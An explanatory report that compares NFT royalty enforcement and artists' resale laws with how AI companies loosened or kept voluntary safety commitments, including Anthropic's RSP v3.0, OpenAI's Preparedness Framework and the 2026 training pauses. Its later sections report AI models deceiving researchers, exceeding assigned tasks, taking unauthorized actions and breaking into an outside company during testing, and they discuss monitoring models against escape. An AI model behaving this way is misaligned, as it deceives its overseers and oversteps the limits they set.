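A buyer could also bribe the seller not to reclaim the NFT, with the seller putting up collateral worth more than the NFT as a guarantee. The collateral could have earned interest elsewhere, so the bribe has to cover the lost interest. Huber and Schlosberg show that this is worthwhile only if

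TN < ρ/R

where N is the number of past owners who need bribing, T is the length of the deal in years, ρ is the royalty rate and R is the annual interest rate. With both rates at 3.5%, a buyer could afford to bribe one person for a year or twelve people for a month. The right to reclaim never expires, so the buyer eventually has to pay the royalty or arrange another deal.

Wrapping still avoids every royalty after the first. The design also made some traders uneasy because they felt someone could buy their NFTs against their will. Huber and Schlosberg advise creators not to use it until at least one marketplace supports it, since a buyer who forgot to pay could lose the NFT.

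### What enforced royalties have earned

There are no reliable public figures for 2025 or 2026 that compare royalties on enforced and unenforced collections, or that show how many creators have adopted enforcement. *Intellectual Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in the NFT Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share of resales that avoid royalties on "non-compliant platforms" at 50% to 60%, but gives no separate figure for ERC-721C tokens. In its survey of 100 creators, 84% used smart-contract royalties, and 59% were unsure whether they would be paid on every platform.

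The closest comparison is still Highlight's from early 2024. Highlight found that OpenSea's average royalty rate was about 2%, but only 0.75% when collections that had enforced payment were excluded. Those collections relied on OpenSea's older enforcement, not on ERC-721C.

Even a good estimate of the effective royalty rate would not show whether enforcement raises a creator's income. A token that imposes a 5% royalty on every marketplace sale will have an effective rate close to 5%, however many sales it prevents. If optional royalties bring in 0.75%, a creator who enforces 5% earns more unless enforcement reduces trading volume by more than 85%. Most creators who care about resale income should therefore earn more by enforcing royalties, provided that enough marketplaces accept their tokens.

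That condition has become harder to meet. Art Blocks writes that in 2026 ERC-721C tokens effectively trade only on OpenSea and sites built on the Payment Processor. Blur never supported ERC-721C, and Magic Eden has closed its Ethereum marketplace. Art Blocks offers enforcement to artists who use its publishing tools, but recommends an ordinary token, partly because ordinary tokens trade everywhere. Artists have to choose before publishing and cannot switch later, although those who chose enforcement can suspend it.

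Companies that run their own trading systems depend less on other marketplaces to enforce royalties. Immutable, which operates a blockchain network for games, requires NFT contracts on that network to use its allowlist. Mooar, a marketplace for the fitness game Stepn, made royalties compulsory on 1 November 2022, days after LooksRare dropped them, according to The Block. Owners of items that are useful mainly inside one game have little reason to trade them elsewhere, particularly if the game's operator can refuse to recognize the new owner.

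The 2021 search by Das and colleagues found hardly any suspected private sales for the games Sorare and Axie. The result fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because OpenSea listed far more NFTs and because Axie moved its trading that year to a separate blockchain, where a search of Ethereum would have missed private deals.

### The artist's resale right

The European Union's *Directive 2001/84/EC* (2001) gives visual artists a royalty whenever an art market professional, such as an auction house or gallery, takes part in a resale of their work. Artists cannot waive the right, even in advance, so a dealer cannot pressure them to give it up. The right lasts until 70 years after the artist's death. The seller owes the royalty, but a member state can make the professional liable as well or instead. For three years after a sale, the artist can require any professional involved to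 provide the information needed to collect the royalty.

The royalty is 4% of the first €50,000 of the sale price (or 5%, if a member state prefers), 3% of the next €150,000, 1% of the next €150,000, 0.5% of the next €150,000, and 0.25% of anything above €500,000. No artist receives more than €12,500 from one sale.

| Resale price | Royalty | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €2,000 | 4% |
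| €200,000 | €6,500 | 3.25% |
| €1 million | €10,000 | 1% |
| €2 million | €12,500 | 0.63% |
| €10 million | €12,500 | 0.13% |

Member states adopted common rules because they feared the kind of competition that later undermined NFT royalties. In 2001, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and the UK did not apply the right, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2012). The directive states that such differences cause "displacement of sales within the Community", meaning owners sell where no royalty is due. The falling rates are also meant to reduce the risk that sales move outside the EU.

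Private sales that don't involve a professional are exempt, so royalties on art have the same gap as those on most ERC-721C tokens. It is also doubtful that the law helps NFT creators, because the directive defines the subject of the right as "the physical work", and a blockchain entry is not a physical work.

### Whether art sales left Britain

The UK introduced the artist's resale right in February 2006 for works by living artists. The country had one of the world's largest art markets, and owners could sell in New York or Switzerland without paying a royalty. Economic theory predicted that some would do so and that UK prices would fall.

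Banternghansa and Graddy (2011), in *The impact of the Droit de Suite in the UK*, tested both predictions. They compared art that the right covered with art that it did not, and the UK with countries where the law had not changed. Farchy and Graddy, in *Study on the Artist's Resale Right*, present the figures, which come from 572,118 auction sales of paintings in five separate years between 1996 and 2007. The number of sales changed as follows between the year to July 2005 and the year to July 2007:

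| Country | Art of the kind the right covers | Other art |
|---|---|---|
| UK | +32% | +21% |
| US | +32% | +11% |
| Switzerland | −51% | −25% |

Sales of the covered art grew equally fast in the UK and the US, so the UK's share of their combined sales stayed at 74%. Switzerland, which should have gained from the change, sold 49 such works in the later year, down from 101. Prices did not suffer either. In the UK, they rose faster for covered art (7.7% a year) than for other art (5.5%), while in the US they rose more slowly for covered art (4.2%) than for other art (5.2%).

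The sales figures do not rule out a small loss. Covered art outpaced other art by 21 percentage points in the US and by only 11 in the UK, so the UK might have sold somewhat more covered art without the royalty. The study also ends 17 months after the law took effect, in the middle of a boom.

In a later study of a longer period, Capelle-Blancard, Farchy and Moureau (2016) examined public auctions of the world's most valuable works from 2002 to 2014. That period includes the UK's 2012 extension of the right to artists who had died within the previous 70 years. They also found that the right did not harm the UK market, whichever method they used.

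The small sums at stake are a likely reason. Moving a €10 million painting to New York saves the seller €12,500, which could easily be less than the cost of shipping and insurance. A 5% NFT royalty on the same price would be €500,000, and the owner could avoid it by choosing another website. Resale royalties amount to only 0.03% of the value of the art market, according to the European Parliament's 2012 resolution, as recorded by Parltrack. The British evidence shows that a low, capped royalty can survive competition from countries without one, but it is a poor guide to the effects of typical NFT rates.

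### California's resale royalty

California had required a 5% royalty on resales of fine art since 1977. The law applied if the sale took place in California or if the seller lived there, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015). The second condition stopped Californians from avoiding the royalty by selling in New York.

Compliance with the royalty was "spotty", according to the Daily Journal's *Shortening California's reach*, and in 2011 the painter Chuck Close and others sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay. If nobody made the auction houses pay the royalty, they did not have to move sales out of California to avoid it, so California's experience is weak evidence of how far the law drove sales elsewhere.

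A district court threw out the whole law. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restored part of it but struck out the rule on sales by Californians in other states. According to Willamette Law Online's *Sam Francis Found. v. Christies* (2015), the court struck out that rule because the US Constitution bars a state from regulating commerce wholly outside its borders. A Californian could now legally avoid the royalty by selling a painting in New York.

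Three years later, the Ninth Circuit's *Close v. Sotheby's* (2018) held that federal copyright law overrode California's royalty for all sales after 1 January 1978. Claims survived only for earlier sales, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Close v. Sotheby's, Inc* (2018), so the law still covered only about one year of sales. The EU could require the same royalty in all its member states, but California could not apply its royalty to its residents' sales in other states.

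## AI safety commitments that were loosened or not kept

An AI company can change a voluntary safety commitment by publishing a new version, and several have done so. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. OpenAI had already allowed itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. Both companies also made changes with no obvious link to competition. Many companies never showed that they had kept their 2023 promises to the White House.

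### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The promise was a set of if-then rules, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

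Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and it warned in earlier versions that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But until it revised the policy, the duty to stop applied regardless of what its rivals did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

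| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay in two situations, both defined by where competitors stand |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever rivals do |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required, but mostly undefined | Recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
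| Public reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The duty to delay now covers only "highly capable" models, which Version 3.0 defines as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse.

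If Anthropic and one careless rival were both about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic would have no duty to wait, because it would not be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be careful. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in this situation, and the old promise would have required one.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This wording dates from an April revision that Anthropic called mostly a clarification. Anthropic could keep this commitment without ever pausing, because it promises only to consider it.

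### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the most quoted explanation in an interview with TIME. According to Futurism, he said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company's announcement gives a fuller account, with three reasons:

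- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic had expected to know when a model became dangerous. But its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
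- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. It found that they had moved slowly, and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Requirements that one company could not meet.** The higher levels might have called for protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which considers that standard of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

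Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so they were easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Competition matters most to the third reason, because a very expensive safeguard is harder to afford if rivals do without it. But Anthropic does not claim that rivals had already made its promise too expensive to keep. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. Version 3.0 says the situation it fears, in which one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of competition it expected, before it had lost any customers through a pause. Magic Eden, by contrast, had already lost up to 30 percentage points of market share when it made royalties optional.

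### Whether a lone pause would help

In its defence, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

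The strength of this argument depends on the risk. If a rival's model already gives people dangerous help with weapons, holding back a similar model does little to protect anyone. But a pause removes the danger that Anthropic's own model will sabotage its developers' work or escape their control, whatever rivals do. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every leading company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

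Critics can also point out that the old promise was most useful when rivals were careless. A company that will stop only when its competitors are careful or far behind has promised to stop when doing so would put it at little disadvantage. An unconditional promise might have put pressure on other companies and on governments, but only if they believed Anthropic would keep it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of the people behind the policy, lists a substantial voluntary pause in AI development as "not a core goal". Its stated aims include shaping later regulation and building agreement about the risks. Many outsiders had understood the policy differently, and its plain wording supported their reading.

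In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, worry that other companies will use the change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". Still, they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not follow in practice. They welcome the new risk reports, but note that these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

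### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a matching clause. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is broader than the announcement suggests, because it also applies when a rival has only developed such a system. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards in that area of risk, but only if it

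- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

These conditions make the clause stricter than OpenSea's earnings matching, which lets the marketplace cut a creator's royalty to the lowest rate available elsewhere. But OpenAI's limit depends on the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards of 4, OpenAI could go down to 5. If a newcomer then released one with safeguards of 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

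That requirement should be hardest to meet for dangers that come from the model itself. A rival's unsafe model may make OpenAI's refusal to answer weapons questions less useful, but an uncontrolled OpenAI model would still be just as dangerous.

Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect similar models, when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This is part of the ordinary review, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker protection because of a rival without formally using the clause or having to announce an adjustment. Anthropic's version 3.0 allows a similar argument, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must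 both approve.

The day after the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out the clause. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the more basic problem that the new framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It calls the framework clearly better than the old one, but says that it "isn't much of a commitment" for this reason. If the starting requirement is that vague, outsiders may not be able to tell when OpenAI has lowered it.

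### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and has announced none. In a separate May 2026 document on how it complies with Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework for reasons unrelated to rivals' safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking,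 and had paused some of its work.

The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached that level, and its link for the framework went to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still "working on a framework" for documenting the safety of its training runs. OpenAI therefore seems to have missed its target for the update, though it had called this an expectation and not a promise.

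The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a broader condition than OpenAI's. Under the framework, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, and some of the measures are presented as recommendations to the whole industry. The framework does not require the company to remain more careful than its least careful rival. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later when it separated its own plans from its advice to the industry.

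Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, makes its commitment depend on competitors less directly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but its test for that risk was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gave people only what they could already get elsewhere would pass, so the promise restricts Meta less as other available models become more dangerous.

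xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numerical limits in its framework of August 2025. For example, its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. A limit of this kind does not move when a rival's standards fall, although xAI can rewrite it.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. They covered safety testing, security and openness with the public. The most thorough check of whether the companies kept them is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

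Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For each question, they searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two team members scored every answer separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

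| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average is 53%. (The study prints Adobe's score as 37%, but lists Adobe between companies with 50% and 43%. The printed averages also come out right only if Adobe has 50%.)

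Scores varied even more by type of promise. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound so people can identify them, although half of the companies passed easily because they made no models that generate either. They averaged 53% on sharing information about risks, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

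Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Eleven scored zero. The study gives the average as both 17% and 23%, but only 17% fits the individual companies' scores.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues respond that every question about the security of model weights was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, since the study gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did things that worked against them.

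The study is weak evidence about competition because it scored each company only once and so cannot show whether anyone's behavior got worse as rivals caught up. The companies competing most directly at the frontier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored highest. They may have had more staff to write reports, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers were already doing much of what they promised. Still, this ranking would be surprising if competition had quickly destroyed the commitments.

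Commercial interest seems to have shaped which promises companies kept. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. OpenAI had the highest score but did not earn the points for reporting its models' limitations or for describing their appropriate uses.

The administration that took office in 2025 rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the voluntary commitments. In those commitments, the companies said they intended to follow them until laws on the same subjects took effect.

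### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

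About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments.

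The Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks are too high is much more demanding than the promise to publish a safety framework. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have started to require large developers to publish such frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the more demanding promise, because it allows Anthropic to go ahead with a model even if it cannot make the strong safety argument that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own limits, but then a company could keep the promise by changing its limits.

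### How many changes competition explains

The table lists the main ways Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their written policies, with the reasons they gave. It leaves out changes that made the policies stricter, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to let its oversight trust request outside reviews.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months of improvements to a model between full risk assessments, instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time to develop better ones |
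| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker | **Competition** |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | It does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question |
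| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop whatever rivals do | **Competition**, unclear thresholds and politics |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely |

Companies cited competition for two of the seven changes. OpenAI has not announced any reduction in its safeguards under its clause, so Anthropic's change of February 2026 is the only case in which a company withdrew a major promise and gave competition as a reason. Competition was only one of Anthropic's three reasons, and the company was preparing for a situation that had not yet occurred. The change is a good example, but only one, of how competition can weaken a commitment.

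Critics may suspect that competition played a part in other cases. The May 2025 change is the most suspicious, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard. Delaying a model until the company could also guard against insiders would have lost it time against its rivals. But the timing is the only evidence that competition was the reason, and Anthropic's explanation is at least plausible. It was mainly worried about large numbers of people misusing a model, who would be more likely to get around its restrictions than to obtain a stolen copy.

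OpenAI also drew objections for dropping the persuasion category from its framework. The original version had a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reason for dropping the category "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Removing a category of tests probably saves some time before a release, but nothing in the public record links this decision to a particular rival.

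The stated reasons could understate or overstate the role of competition. A company has little to gain from admitting that it cut back on safety to release a model sooner, so competition may have prompted more of these changes than the table shows. But a company that wants to drop an inconvenient promise can also blame its rivals, which sounds better than admitting that the promise was too expensive or badly written.

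Measurement problems explain at least as much of the record as competition does. Anthropic repeatedly found that it had promised to apply tests and thresholds before anyone knew how to make them work. NFT marketplaces didn't have this problem, because anyone could check whether a seller had paid a 5% royalty.

### What it costs to break a promise

Wang and colleagues point out that there is no formal penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. Some people reply that a company that breaks one can still lose its reputation and its staff, and may face legal claims if it misled the public.

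The damage to reputation is real but hard to measure. News reports described Anthropic's new policy as abandoning its central safety promise, which is awkward for a company known for caution. But business customers choose a model largely for its abilities and price, and they can approve of a promise without paying more for it. NFT traders behaved similarly when royalties became optional.

Employees may be a stronger check, because they know more than outsiders about whether the company follows its own rules, and a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect the people who make them, and does not let contracts stop employees from publicly criticizing its safety record. It has also decided to show full risk reports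 to fewer people, which weakens this check somewhat, although all regular staff still receive versions with minimal redactions.

The legal risk is greatest for a company that breaks a promise in secret. US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, even about things a company had no duty to do. If a company says it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, regulators or customers could have a case against it. Their case would be much weaker if the company announced a new policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their published policies accurate, but it does little to stop them from promising less.

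Newer safety laws can require a company to follow the framework it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in its compliance framework and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's document for regulators covers only the relevant parts of its approach, and OpenAI keeps the practices it describes as going beyond the law in the Preparedness Framework. This separation probably makes it legally safer for both companies to promise more than the law requires, and also easier to withdraw those extra promises.

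## Costly restraint by AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training. Even after that, it and OpenAI held back models or stopped training several times that year. They did so in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These delays would be hard to explain if companies simply dropped whatever cost them business, as the NFT marketplaces eventually did.

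| Date (2026) | What the company held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a similar model with safeguards | Its hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI: some training of models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra was at the Critical level |
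| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
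| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Misuse |
| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | An experiment in slowing AI that improves AI |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

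Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model. It did so because of what the model could do, having already dropped its unconditional promise to stop. But Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait two months with little risk of being overtaken. OpenSea likewise lost little by collecting creator royalties while it had no close rival.

Limited release did spread, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had its own reason to do this, since its model Astra was also unusually good at hacking.

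### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

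OpenAI also now monitors far more of its internal training and testing for unauthorized behavior, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. This cost resembles a creator royalty more closely than a pause does, because it recurs with every run, with no end date, and a rival can save money by monitoring less.

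Part of the August slowdown looks like OpenAI keeping a promise. Its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, and the company tightened its monitoring of Astra on 7 August, when it had only preliminary evidence and could have waited for firmer results. But it was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, and any business would want to prevent a repeat, even without a promise. The delay to customers was also short, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

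OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause, which covered both training and evaluation, from 20 September to 1 October. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers continued as usual. It also reported that OpenAI would not restart the paused training run and would begin a new one with more work on alignment. OpenAI thus lost 11 days and some of the work it had put into the paused run.

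OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause can free chips for paying customers, so this one may have cost OpenAI less than it appears. The shortage probably doesn't fully explain the pause, because it gave OpenAI no reason to abandon a run it had already partly paid for.

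In the week of OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By 1 September it had paused some of its own training and evaluations, after Claude models took unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. Anthropic's own incidents are enough to explain this change, so it is weak evidence that one company's pause leads a rival to pause.

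Some people in the industry credited employees for the pauses, according to Fortune (2026). In July, staff at leading AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures that asks the US government to support tools for slowing the whole field. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the statement, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

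### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters also reported the decision, citing The Wall Street Journal.

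This is the clearest case of a safety test stopping a launch. OpenAI publicly gave up a nearly finished product that outsiders expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

The sacrifice was still fairly small. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it already had a very strong new model to sell. An AI agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and business customers might have rejected it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, a month or two after its predecessor's planned release date. The timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem quickly or accepted behavior in November that it had refused in September.

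### The September calls for a slowdown

In mid-September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Their agreement followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of a threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

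The calls were for a conditional slowdown, to be reached through agreement among the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, and eventually through an understanding with China. Anthropic would act alone only in giving outside evaluators offices, laptops and nearly the same access as employees. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

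According to Siddiqui, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with OpenAI's rivals, at a staff meeting. In public, he welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI did not have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued, which postponed a chance to raise a very large sum.

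The outside evaluators are the best example so far of one company's step spreading to another. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. A White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei thinks recruitment helps such practices spread. He writes that when new hires tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. But accepting outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing training, and no company has yet agreed to slow its training to match a rival.

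### Anthropic's measures in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

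The delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses because no accident had forced Anthropic to act. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would also use up nearly half of its lead.

However, outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic would have done without the pause. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose the company if the delay were a cover. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, in which case Anthropic may have lost little time relative to its closest competitor.

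Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause has no end date, so it could become expensive, but Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough.

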